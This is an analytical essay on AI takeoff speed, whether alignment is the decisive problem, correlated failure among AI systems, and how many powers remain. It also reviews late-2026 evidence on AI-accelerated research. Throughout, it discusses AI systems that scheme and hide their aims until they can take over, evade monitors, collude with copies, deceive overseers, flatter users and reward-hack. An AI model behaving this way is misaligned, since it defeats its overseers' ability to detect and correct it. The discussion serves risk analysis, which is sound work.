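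Protective technology and law enforcement can support each other, but one can't always replace the other. Kokotajlo prefers protective technology where possible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't give everyone body armour. Societies may also have to rely on law enforcement if no vaccine or filter can stop a pathogen. Pilz and colleagues advise governments to look out early for capabilities that strongly favour attack and to prepare ways of restricting their spread. In a world with several powers, restricting their spread means persuading rivals to accept the same restrictions and let others verify their compliance.

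## Can alignment remain the one decisive problem in a slow takeoff?

Success in a slow takeoff among many developers requires defense, restraint and agreements between rivals as well as alignment. Alignment can still be the one bottleneck if it is much less likely to succeed than the other conditions. An earlier illustration assumed that a slow takeoff would raise the chance of solving alignment from 0.2 to 0.7. Suppose instead that the chance stays at 0.2, and that four other conditions each have a 0.9 chance of being met. Raising the chance of alignment by five percentage points then adds about 0.033 to the overall chance of success, while doing the same for any other condition adds only about 0.007.

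### More time may not be enough

Byrnes argued in 2021 that a slow takeoff might not be enough to solve alignment, because programmers can have a misbehaving program in front of them and still not know how to fix it. Whether there is enough time depends on how long the takeoff lasts and how long alignment takes to solve, and nobody knows either figure. Byrnes thought a hundred years would be plenty, and that ten might be enough if alignment had a cheap, simple solution that also worked on stronger systems and somebody found it immediately.

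Adoption takes time too. If researchers took seven years to find a solution and everyone else took five to adopt it, a ten-year takeoff would be two years too short.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, Howe and others, 2025) is more pessimistic. This essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, says alignment could easily take several generations of researchers. If so, a ten-year takeoff is hardly better than a ten-week one, unless AI can do most of the research.

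### A gradual takeoff still has a first attempt

A long enough takeoff would answer Byrnes's objection, but Yudkowsky thinks alignment methods would face a "first critical try" at any takeoff speed, once AI became able to take over. In the discussion below *The Problem*, he compares this to raising a dragon in a city. However much its keepers learn from the baby dragon, they must eventually trust those lessons with an adult that can defeat the army, whether it takes a day or a decade to grow up. Сhanging the example to a hundred dragons with a hundred owners, maturing at different rates, doesn't remove the difficulty, because the dragons as a group will at some point be strong enough to burn the city.

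Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make the same argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They call the periods on either side of that point Before and After. The book's online supplement, quoted in a reader's comment on *A non review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, gives the hypothetical example of testing whether a colleague called Bob would make a safe dictator by first making him mock dictator of a town. The test reveals little, because the townspeople can still beat Bob up, and he knows it. An AI that behaves well when it has no real chance of taking over may likewise behave differently when it has one.

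Developers could try to fool an AI into thinking it had such a chance, but this becomes harder the better the AI understands its situation. One commenter on *The Problem* compares developers to engineers who must test a satellite in "test mode" and launch it in "launch mode", even though the two modes run substantially different code.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, accepts that some risk is unavoidable but thinks Yudkowsky hasn't shown that it is high. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even if nobody has tested it there. To judge whether alignment methods will still work once AI is able to take over, we need to know what changes at that point and why it would break them.

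Shlegeris distinguishes the level of ability at which AI systems start plotting against people from the level at which a plot would succeed. If systems start plotting well before they could succeed, developers can catch weak systems at it and learn which remedies work. If they start only well after, developers will first have very capable systems that aren't plotting and can help with alignment. The worst case is that systems reach both levels at the same time.

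Takeoff speed matters even if Yudkowsky is right that there is always a first attempt. Suppose the two thresholds are three years apart at the present rate of progress. If progress becomes 36 times faster, they are a month apart, which leaves little time to discover a problem, let alone fix it. A slow takeoff leaves more time between the thresholds, unless they come at the same level of ability.

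#### How many things change at once?

Yudkowsky replied with an invented example in which two dozen things change between the last safe system and the first dangerous one. Developers notice early signs of twelve and correctly imagine six more, but miss the other six. The changes they missed cause one-third of their solutions to fail, and everyone dies as a result.

Another commenter objected that two-thirds might be enough if the solutions backed each other up. For instance, developers could run several monitors and shut the AI down if any one of them detected a plot. Suppose there are six safeguards, each with an independent two-thirds chance of working. The chance of safety is about 0.09 if all six must work, but over 0.99 if only one has to.

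So Yudkowsky's example implies disaster only if most safeguards are separately necessary, or if they fail together. The second possibility is serious because an AI, unlike a satellite component, could look for ways to pass its tests, and one that understood how the monitors worked might find a way around all of them.

#### Would there be failures along the way?

In the main reply to *A non review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, an alignment researcher argues that Bob, the hypothetical AI, would have many jobs before he became dictator. AI systems already do short programming tasks, and developers will gradually give them the work of interns, then of senior staff, then of managers. For disaster to come as a surprise, every generation of AI would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, which the researcher finds very unlikely. On this view,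 humanity would have many chances rather than one, though it could still fail at all of them.

A critic answered that failures along the way might lead developers to stop only the plots they could see. After their last improvement to the monitors, the developers would still have to rely on them in a situation they had never been able to test.

Both points seem right. Every takeoff has an untested step, but calling it a first attempt doesn't tell us how likely it is to succeed. That depends on how similar the last safe systems are to the first dangerous ones, and especially on whether the systems are hiding something. More time provides more evidence about honest mistakes, but it may provide much less about a plot that the AI is able to conceal.

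### What could people do with years of human-level AI?

*The Problem* suggests that AI greatly surpasses people at a skill soon after first acquiring it. Shlegeris joined the discussion because he thought this left out several years when AI would be near human level. He thought those years could matter a great deal, partly because developers could give such AI tasks they wouldn't trust to a superintelligence. He still put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%.

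One of the essay's editors was about 70% confident that most of its arguments also held in a slow takeoff. A defender of the essay asked whether three years with near-human AI would change the conclusion, and a critic answered that those years would make takeover about a third as likely. If the risk were otherwise 80%, it would fall to about 27%. That is close to the assumption that a slow takeoff raises the chance of solving alignment from 20% to 70%, which lowers the chance of failure from 80% to 30%.

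Shlegeris also disagreed with what he took to be Yudkowsky's view, that humanity would lose even with a ten-year pause to use human-level AI to work on aligning superintelligence. Another participant thought this overstated Yudkowsky's pessimism, and guessed that he would still expect failure but give humanity noticeably better odds. Researchers might not do the work needed to control the AI safely for that long. Alignment might also need a kind of "technical philosophy" that people could only partly hand over to machines, and that AI companies weren't pursuing.

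Another commenter said it would be reasonable to spend a thousand years on careful research to avoid extinction. That may be true, but a ten-year pause could still be the better goal if it is much easier to get.

#### Handing the research to AI

Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood, gave the most detailed account of how the time could help. He considered a case in which developers have AI systems that outperform the best human experts at AI research, safety research and philosophy, and that try hard to do the right thing even when nobody can check their answers. He guessed that a company might then have three million years of AI labor per calendar year, with each copy working at 50 times human speed. If a fifth of that labor went into alignment, two months would provide about as much work as 10,000 top experts could do in eight years, and six months would provide about 25 years' worth.

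This is a strong reply to the claim that alignment needs generations of researchers, at least for work that is mostly thinking. Experiments that need a lot of computing power wouldn't speed up as much. By Greenblatt's numbers, the useful period could be short. A takeoff lasting a year or two might contain enough of this labor, although most people wouldn't call it slow.

The editor replied that Greenblatt was assuming much of what he needed to show, since the plan starts with AI that is already aligned. Developers would have to solve two alignment problems instead of one, first for the human-level systems and then for their superintelligent successors. The editor also saw no reason why AI should speed up safety work more than capabilities work.

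Greenblatt thought it about 60% likely that systems at this level wouldn't scheme, meaning hide their real aims until they had a chance to pursue them. He put about 35% on the systems not scheming, doing good alignment research, and people having long enough to use it. These figures imply that if the systems don't scheme, the chance of the other two conditions both holding is a little under 60%. He thought other routes to safety would add to the 35%, but he would be very skeptical of anyone who put the risk of this approach below 3%.

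The plan also needs developers to spend their time on safety. Shlegeris, defending the value of experiments, expected real companies to be "wildly more reckless" than the careful developers in his argument. If developers have enough time to solve alignment but competition stops them from using it, work on restraint is more useful than work on alignment. MIRI also recommends a political approach, in which governments build an "off switch" for advanced AI development and eventually halt progress towards superintelligence. A very low chance of solving alignment can therefore be a reason to work on something else, if that is the only way to get enough time.

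### When many systems fail as one

Having many developers may protect less than it seems to, even if each has a good chance of success. Hubinger (2020), in *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, argued that advanced AI systems would probably be much alike, and that either nearly all would be aligned or nearly all would be misaligned. He considered this compatible with a slow takeoff and many powerful actors.

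Hubinger's argument is mainly about cost. Training the first advanced system will be far more expensive than running copies of it, so most organizations will buy access instead of training their own. A government that doesn't want to depend on a foreign system may build a rival, but it will probably copy a method that has already worked, because a failed training run would be so expensive. Developers will then use the first systems to build their successors, which may inherit the same faults. Smaller and more reckless developers will come later, and he expects the leading systems to be well ahead of theirs by then.

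The earlier model assumed that ten developers succeed or fail independently, each with a 0.9 chance of building an aligned system. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance of safety is 0.9 no matter how many misaligned systems the aligned ones could contain, because a failure leaves no aligned systems. The table also includes a middle case, with a 50% chance that the developers succeed or fail together and a 50% chance that they do so independently.

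| Misaligned systems the others can contain | Independent | Half the time together | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| One | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Two | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Three | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Correlated failure can improve safety. If one misaligned system is enough for a catastrophe, ten developers are much safer sharing a single 0.9 chance of success than needing ten separate successes. But correlation makes defense less valuable. When failures are independent, learning to contain three misaligned systems instead of one raises the chance of safety from 0.74 to 0.99. When all ten developers succeed or fail together, it adds nothing, and only better alignment helps. In the middle case, defense still helps but can't raise the chance of safety above 0.95.

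Correlation also weakens Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument that a large population of superintelligences would almost certainly include some allies for humanity. If each system has a one in ten chance of being aligned, but either all of them are aligned or none are, the chance of having no allies is 90%, the same as with a single system.

#### Are the models really so alike?

One critic of Hubinger's essay replied that systems that share an algorithm can have different alignment problems, because developers train them further for different jobs and that training might affect whether they are aligned. The critic expected most systems to be about equally aligned, but only because people would work to align them. Hubinger thought this further training mostly determines which task a general system does, without changing its ultimate goals.

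Flattery is one fault with an obvious common cause. MIRI describes it as a predictable result of training models to give answers that people rate highly, which it considers the most important alignment technique in today's systems. In 2025, a commenter on *The Problem* pointed out that OpenAI's ChatGPT had flattered users even though OpenAI had trained and instructed it not to and it had passed several internal tests. Any developer relying on similar training and tests could miss the same fault.

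Deception has also appeared in more than one company's models. Anthropic researchers trained a model with secret instructions and found that it could keep them secret during evaluations. MIRI says that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had similar findings for OpenAI's o1-preview. The two cases are only loosely comparable, because Anthropic deliberately gave its model the secret instructions.

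These cases suggest that different developers' models can fail in the same way, but they don't show that the models would fail together. Giving two developers' models the same tasks would test this better. If each misbehaves on 10% of the tasks, both should misbehave on about 1% if their failures are independent, or on 10% if they always fail on the same tasks. Some evidence also suggests that one developer can reduce a common fault without waiting for the others. A participant in the discussion of *The Problem* cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 as a sign that "reward hacking", or getting a high score without doing the intended task, had fallen as methods improved.

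#### Would there be a warning?

Hubinger thought that similar systems would also give less warning. A lone misaligned AI might attempt a takeover with poor odds because it expects a system with different goals to replace it. If it expects its replacement to have much the same goals, it can wait for better odds.

His critic listed several kinds of warning that don't depend on such a gamble. An incompetent AI might try to deceive people and get caught, or researchers might demonstrate the problem in a lab. An AI might also succeed at something smaller than taking over the world, such as tricking a CEO into handing over the company's money.

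This disagreement was partly about what counts as a warning. One participant originally meant deaths or millions of dollars in losses, whereas the critic would count any evidence that could convince most experts. The difference matters in a slow takeoff because laboratory evidence may be enough for researchers to improve their methods, but governments may not force competitors to use those methods until somebody gets hurt.

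### Would misaligned systems side with each other?

A slow takeoff might still be safe if misaligned systems kept each other in check. One critic of *The Problem* expects dozens or hundreds of AI designs to work in competing firms, and argues that such firms can serve people better than their members' motives would suggest. For example, a baker sells bread to earn a living, but customers benefit because they could buy from other bakers instead.

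One reply was that the misaligned systems might be instances of only a few models, and that scheming models of the same kind would be "highly mutually aligned". Unlike rival bakers, who each want the money for themselves, two copies of an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible have little reason to compete, because paperclips made by either copy serve the same goal. MIRI adds that trade protects the weaker party only while the stronger one gains more from trading than from taking everything.

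But similar systems don't necessarily have the same goals. Humans are very similar to one another and still fight, and even identical AI systems could conflict if each aimed to benefit itself or its own user. Hubinger's critic also saw no reason why misaligned systems should all have the same wrong goal.

A conspiracy is harder to keep secret when it depends on more independent decisions. Suppose ten misaligned systems plan a takeover, and each has a 5% chance of telling people about it. If they decide independently, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. If they are copies that always make the same choice, the chance is 5%. Developers could therefore make a plot more likely to be exposed by training their systems differently from one another, even if this didn't make any system better aligned. They would also need to give each system a safe way to report a plot and a reason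 to expect a reward for doing so.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think having many different AIs would protect humanity. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, a supplement to their book, they write that it hardly matters whether one AI or a group of them takes power from humanity. In another supplement, *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, they grant that if people could make one AI in ten good, the good ones might secure a tenth of the universe for humanity, but they think developers are nowhere near that success rate.

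Cooperation among misaligned systems is most dangerous when most systems are misaligned. If three out of ten are misaligned, they are harder to contain when they join forces, but they still face seven aligned systems. If nine are misaligned, it matters far more whether the one aligned system faces nine competing systems or a single alliance. The argument from cooperation therefore depends heavily on alignment being unlikely or failures being correlated.

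### What each side would have to show

A review in Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. The answers could be quite different in a slow takeoff, and people can look for some of them now.

Yudkowsky asked Shlegeris how many new failures he would need to see before expecting another. Researchers have been surprised to find that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly in general, and that one model can pass traits to another through apparently unrelated data. Shlegeris said he would start to expect a surprise with every tenfold increase in effective compute if surprises like these kept appearing at that rate and researchers couldn't find them in weaker models even when they looked. He didn't think many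 of the surprises so far had been impossible to find in weaker models. Yudkowsky answered that what researchers could have found earlier doesn't matter if they didn't find it.

People who think alignment will remain decisive would have to show that important failures keep appearing without usable warning, or that developers keep missing the warnings they get. Their opponents would have to show that methods that work on one generation of AI usually work on the next, including when the AI has a reason to hide its aims. One skeptic in the discussion of *A non review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* wanted current models to almost never delete a user's code, lie in their written reasoning, or fail in similar ways on tasks within their ability before developers built stronger ones. Another skeptic worried that researchers would treat every fall in the failure rate as progress, even if it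 was weak evidence about the dangerous cases.

Even very strong evidence that alignment is hard wouldn't show that it is the only bottleneck. If the chance of solving alignment stays at 0.2, but the leading powers also have only a 0.2 chance of avoiding a catastrophic war, then raising either chance by one percentage point improves the overall odds by the same amount. Neither Yudkowsky's first-attempt argument nor Hubinger's case for correlated failure gives any reason to think peace is more likely than that.

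## Does takeoff speed decide how many powers remain?

Writers usually pair a fast takeoff with one winner and a slow takeoff with many powers. If that pairing is unreliable, we can't tell from a takeoff's speed how many problems people have to solve, because some problems last only while several powers remain.

### Comparing the lead with the takeoff

Bostrom linked takeoff speed to the number of powers that remain by comparing the leading project's head start with the length of the takeoff. A project with a six-month lead would finish a three-month takeoff three months before the next project began its own. If takeoff lasted five years, the next project would be four and a half years into its own takeoff when the leader finished.

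A lead shorter than the takeoff can still leave one project far ahead if most of the progress comes near the end. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote an example from *Superintelligence* in which takeoff lasts a year and the leader is six months ahead. The leader reaches "crossover", the point at which the AI becomes the main source of its own improvement, after nine months, and strong superintelligence three months later. The second project starts in month six and reaches crossover in month fifteen, three months after the leader has finished.

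Grace pointed out, however, that before crossover most of the leader's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which is therefore probably improving about as fast as the leader. A follower that can use the same outside work might start its final period of rapid improvement less than six months behind.

### What a three-month lead is worth

A lead of a given length represents more progress when progress is faster. A three-month lead equals six months of progress at the old pace if progress doubles in speed, and two and a half years if it speeds up tenfold. Cotra thinks a country with a six-month lead in AI would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage if that lead put its weapons centuries ahead. For six months to bring two centuries of progress, the pace would have to be 400 times the old one.

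This arithmetic assumes that the leader stays three months ahead while everything accelerates. That may be hard if most progress comes from public research, which helps everyone. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo compares the competitors to two identical cars and public research to a wind that blows on both at once. Cars that join a highway three seconds apart stay three seconds apart as they speed up, although the distance between them grows. But if most of their acceleration comes from the wind, the gap in seconds shrinks.

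Suppose the leader has 30 secret ideas and its rival learns 120 ideas a year, which puts the rival three months behind. If public research makes everyone's progress ten times as fast, the rival can learn 30 ideas in about nine days. To stay three months ahead, the leader now needs 300 secret ideas.

Secret ideas spread through theft, leaks, publication and departing employees. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which became much easier to reproduce once OpenAI had announced it with a graph of how its performance rose with computing power. Rivals can also train models on the outputs of a leader's model (distillation).

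The Chinese technology column *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that American security agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI all acted against distillation in the months before October 2026. Afterward, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro still narrowed the gap with the best American models. 佘 takes this as evidence that Chinese developers don't depend on copying, though they may have done some before the defenses tightened.

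Pausing for safety also shortens a lead. If AI progress becomes ten times faster, a one-month pause gives rivals time to make as much progress as they once made in ten months.

A leader can lengthen its lead by buying more computing power, or by using its best AI only internally. Internal use keeps ideas from rivals and leaves more chips for research, but it gives up sales. Secrecy may also become more valuable as research accelerates, because spies and recruiters still work at human speed. If a rival steals the leader's ideas once a year, a leader whose research is ten times as fast develops ten times as many new ideas between thefts. Fewer people would also know the leader's secrets if AI systems did most of the research.

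### Can the length of the takeoff drop out?

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model, the length of takeoff doesn't affect how many powers remain. Every AI takes equally long to get through takeoff, so a longer takeoff delays the leader's attack and the follower's defense by the same amount. However long takeoff lasts, the attack succeeds if preparing it takes less time than the follower's lag plus the time needed for a defense.

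But takeoff speed can still matter through the remaining terms. Suppose the follower is three months behind, an attack takes twelve months to prepare and a defense takes six. The follower's defense is ready in month nine, before the attack, so at least two powers remain. If faster progress cuts both preparation times to a tenth but leaves the lag unchanged, the attack is ready after 1.2 months and the defense only after 3.6, so the leader wins. If the lag also falls to a tenth, the defense is ready after 0.9 months and two powers remain again. On this model, acceleration favors a single winner only when the lag shrinks proportionally less than the time needed to attack. Kokotajlo's wind raises the same question of whether the lag shrinks by less.

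The model can also be used to calculate the probability of a single winner. With an average lag of 60, an attack time of 6 and a defense time of 3, and little uncertainty about any of them, a single winner is almost certain. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and a defense time of 3, the chance is about 0.3%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give no unit for these numbers, but only the proportions matter. They tentatively consider it fairly likely that defense will take longer than attack, and that the lag will be longer than the attack. Either is enough to produce one winner. They expect the lag to be shorter if there are more projects, and longer if there are sudden jumps in ability.

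In a more realistic version, an AI attacks only if attacking seems worth the risk. If it values victory at 1, leaving its rival alone at 0.6 and a failed attack at 0, it will attack when it thinks its chance of winning is above 60%. If failure would do it little harm, so that a failed attack is worth 0.5, the threshold falls to 20%. A credible threat of retaliation makes failure worse, and so helps several powers survive.

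Attacking becomes less attractive to a leader as the number of rivals grows. A leader with an independent 80% chance of defeating each of five rivals has only about a 33% chance of defeating them all, and it must also divide its resources among the attacks. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has a further reason to defend itself first, because a stronger rival might already be preparing to strike. So a race that begins with many close competitors tends to stay multipolar at any takeoff speed.

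Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein admit that the shape of the takeoff would matter again if an attack's odds of success depended on how capable each side was at the time. That assumption seems more realistic than a fixed preparation time that guarantees success. In Bostrom's example, the follower might have some defense in month twelve, but it would have to stop a superintelligence despite being designed by a system that hasn't reached crossover.

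### A slow takeoff with one winner

Christiano expects the future to resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted this picture but still saw at least a 30% chance that a single project would be able to take over the world.

He argues from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the whole world of 1910. If a thirty-year lead would have been decisive then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be decisive when progress is 10 to 100 times faster.

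Kokotajlo rejected the usual objection that one project would have to out-invent the rest of the world combined, because the leader can use everyone's public discoveries as well as its own secret ones. He imagined the top AI companies "going quiet" with huge investments or government money, and leaks and spying cutting the leader's advantage from a year to six months. He thought six months would then be worth 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. But six months at 10 to 100 times the industrial-era speed is 5 to 50 years of progress, so it would reach his thirty-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

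In his later review, he withdrew a more important step, the assumption that a lead would stay the same number of months long as progress accelerated. If many projects share their discoveries, keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century. He still thought a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a multi-year takeoff could probably win. The argument therefore holds for a slow takeoff if research is concentrated, but mostly fails if it is spread out.

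#### Winning by growing faster

A country might also win without attacking anyone. Forethought argues that once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, countries can turn output into more workers, which produce more output, so the growth rate itself rises. A small lead then widens, as Buterin said it would among AI systems. In Forethought's simple model, each country's growth rate is proportional to its output:

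Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the time in years and k sets the pace of growth. If two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, and k is 0.01, they initially grow at 2% and 1% a year. After 25 years, the larger produces 3 times as much as the smaller, after 40 years 6 times, and after 49 years about 51 times. Real growth would level off before the formula reaches infinity in year 50, but one country could be far ahead by then.

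Trade makes this harder, because the countries left behind can combine. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the others could form a bloc three times its size. To outproduce them all, the United States would first need more than half of world output. Forethought thinks this is plausible, since a relative gain of about eightfold, like Britain's in the Industrial Revolution, would raise the American share to around 70%. The United States would also need foreign parts for its chips, and replacing them might temporarily reduce its output.

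Forethought considers copying to be the strongest objection. An American AI company would earn most by selling its services to places that already have workers and factories. German factories might then build the new robots, which would build more robots in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to forbid fiercely competing companies from making profitable sales. Forethought can imagine an alliance doing so to outgrow authoritarian countries, or a small group doing it after seizing the government.

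The task is harder still for a company. Suppose it acquires $1 trillion of robots and factories and has nine months before its rivals' AI catches up. If its physical capital doubles every month, it will end up with $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. But Forethought expects a doubling to take about a year just after AI reaches human level. More advanced AI could shorten that.

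### A fast takeoff with several winners

Even a fast takeoff can leave several powers if the leaders start close enough together. If three companies are within two weeks of each other and takeoff lasts three months, the other two will be more than four-fifths of the way through takeoff when the first finishes. They could still lose if most of the progress comes in the last two weeks.

Shared suppliers can keep developers close in capability. A supplier that sells to all the leading developers gives them similar computing power. No country can yet make advanced chips alone, so a government that controls part of the supply chain can demand access in return for its cooperation. Shared suppliers matter less if takeoff comes from better software running on chips the leader already owns, because cutting off deliveries would have little effect before the takeoff was over.

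Nuclear weapons are another reason a large lead in AI might not produce a single power. In an interview that Rodriguez summarizes, two guests argue that a country could almost never be certain of destroying a rival's arsenal, because it can't test the attack on the real target. An attack that destroyed 95% of 200 warheads would leave ten, so a country that had lost the AI race could still threaten to destroy several of the winner's cities.

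This protection would last only while the winner couldn't disable or intercept the surviving weapons. In the discussion below Grace's reading guide, Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would probably give someone a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the changes surprised most of the world. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% if what it owned suddenly became far more valuable. He thought clear communication could make this much less likely, since others would invest in the same resources if they saw the change coming.

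### How close is the race in late 2026?

The leading companies are very close on public tests. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first on the group's general index of ability. Google's best model was the closest it had been to the frontier since February.

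The gap is larger between the best closed models and the best "open-weight" ones, whose parameters anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it as the number of days since a public closed model first matched the open model's score. On December 3, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights, and the gap grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

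The gap seems to be wider in cybersecurity. In October, Alexander Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute had reported a gap of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from a range of six to ten months through most of 2025. The two studies tested different models in different ways, so the figures don't show that the gap widened again between July and October.

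The choice of test affects results in other fields too. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed the frontier by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers may tune their models to tests they can see, which would make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

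None of these comparisons includes unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a leading company used a model internally for four months before releasing it, while an open developer published at once, a gap that looked like three months would really be seven. Open developers may also have unreleased models, so the real gap could instead be smaller than the visible one.

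A three-month lead would match Kokotajlo's thirty years only if progress were 120 times as fast as in the industrial era, which is beyond the range he considered. A seven-month lead would need a speedup of about 51 times. The public figures therefore give little support to a slow takeoff with one winner, unless a leader is hiding a much larger advantage or starts to pull away. They are compatible with one American company winning a very fast takeoff. But because the top companies are almost level, the figures give no reason to expect a single winner if takeoff lasts several months.

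### How many conditions remain in each case?

This report has discussed eight conditions so far: alignment, tolerable control of the strongest systems, peace, restraint among competing developers, aligned systems that can compete, avoiding joint harm that nobody intended, lasting influence for ordinary people, and adequate defense. Someone could divide them differently, but each combination of takeoff speed and number of leading powers would still leave a different set of tasks.

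| Takeoff and outcome | What people must secure | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, one winner | Alignment, tolerable control, and peace until the winner is ahead | 3 |
| Slow, one winner | The same three, plus restraint and defense while rivals remain | 5 |
| Fast, several powers | All eight, with little time to prepare | 8 |
| Slow, several powers | All eight, with years to work on them | 8 |

For cases with one winner, the table includes ordinary people's influence under tolerable control. In a fast takeoff with one winner, restraint matters mainly because rushing can cause that winner's alignment to fail. In a slow takeoff, it also matters because several developers may use dangerous systems for years before one of them wins, and each can do harm.

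The number of powers therefore has more effect than speed on how many conditions must be met. Speed mostly changes how likely people are to meet each one. A fast takeoff with several powers could be the worst combination, because rivals would have only months to align their systems, build defenses and agree not to fight. Aligned systems could later help with slower problems such as the loss of human influence, but a war during the takeoff might leave nobody for them to help.

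## What does the evidence say about takeoff speed?

Takeoff speed affects how likely people are to meet the conditions for a safe transition. The most direct evidence about that speed comes from inside AI companies, where AI already helps build its successors. If each improvement helps AI find the next one sooner, takeoff could last months. Otherwise, AI may still improve quickly, but developers could have years to test their safety methods.

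The debate is mainly about software, because companies can rewrite it much faster than they can build chip factories. AI might be able to set off an intelligence explosion by improving its own software, even if the supply of chips stayed the same.

### When does the loop speed up?

Software efficiency is the amount of AI work a company gets from a given amount of computing power. If a company doubles it, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But improvements usually get harder to find, so the larger workforce also faces a harder job.

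The returns parameter, r, measures which effect is stronger. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is 1, twice as much research gives twice the efficiency, and progress continues at a steady exponential rate. An explosion requires r above 1, which means each doubling of research more than doubles efficiency.

To double efficiency again, AI researchers have to do 2^(1/r) times as much work as they did for the previous doubling, but there are now twice as many of them. If AI does all the research and nothing else holds it back, each doubling therefore takes

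2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. This table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months:

| r | Second doubling takes | Ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 17 months | about 9,000 years |
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 12 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.1 years |
| 3.6 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years |

In 2025, Forethought estimated that r was between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. That range covers outcomes from a feedback loop that dies out to one that transforms AI in little more than a year. Forethought also estimated that once AI could do all AI research, better software would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

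Scarce hardware could slow the loop, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple economic model that gives equal weight to labor and computing power for experiments, so research input is proportional to the square root of their product. With a fixed number of chips, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies research input by only 1.41, and the loop accelerates only if r is above 2. Better software can also reduce the computing power that experiments need, which would lessen this drag. Some estimates of r may already account for scarce chips, and discounting those again would be a mistake.

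Tasks that AI can't do also limit takeoff speed. If AI instantly finishes 90% of a project and people need as long as ever for the other 10%, the project goes ten times as fast. At 99%, it goes a hundred times as fast. Automating the last few tasks therefore matters more than automating the first few, and research might speed up only modestly until AI can do nearly all of it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

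The best measurement so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and finished in late October. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze the data.

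METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

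When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. At that rate, a year would produce about seventeen months of progress at the old pace instead of twenty-four. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but was very unsure. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. Other factors had probably contributed more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

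Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and said it wanted to withhold details that could help its competitors move faster. METR also found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too, according to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

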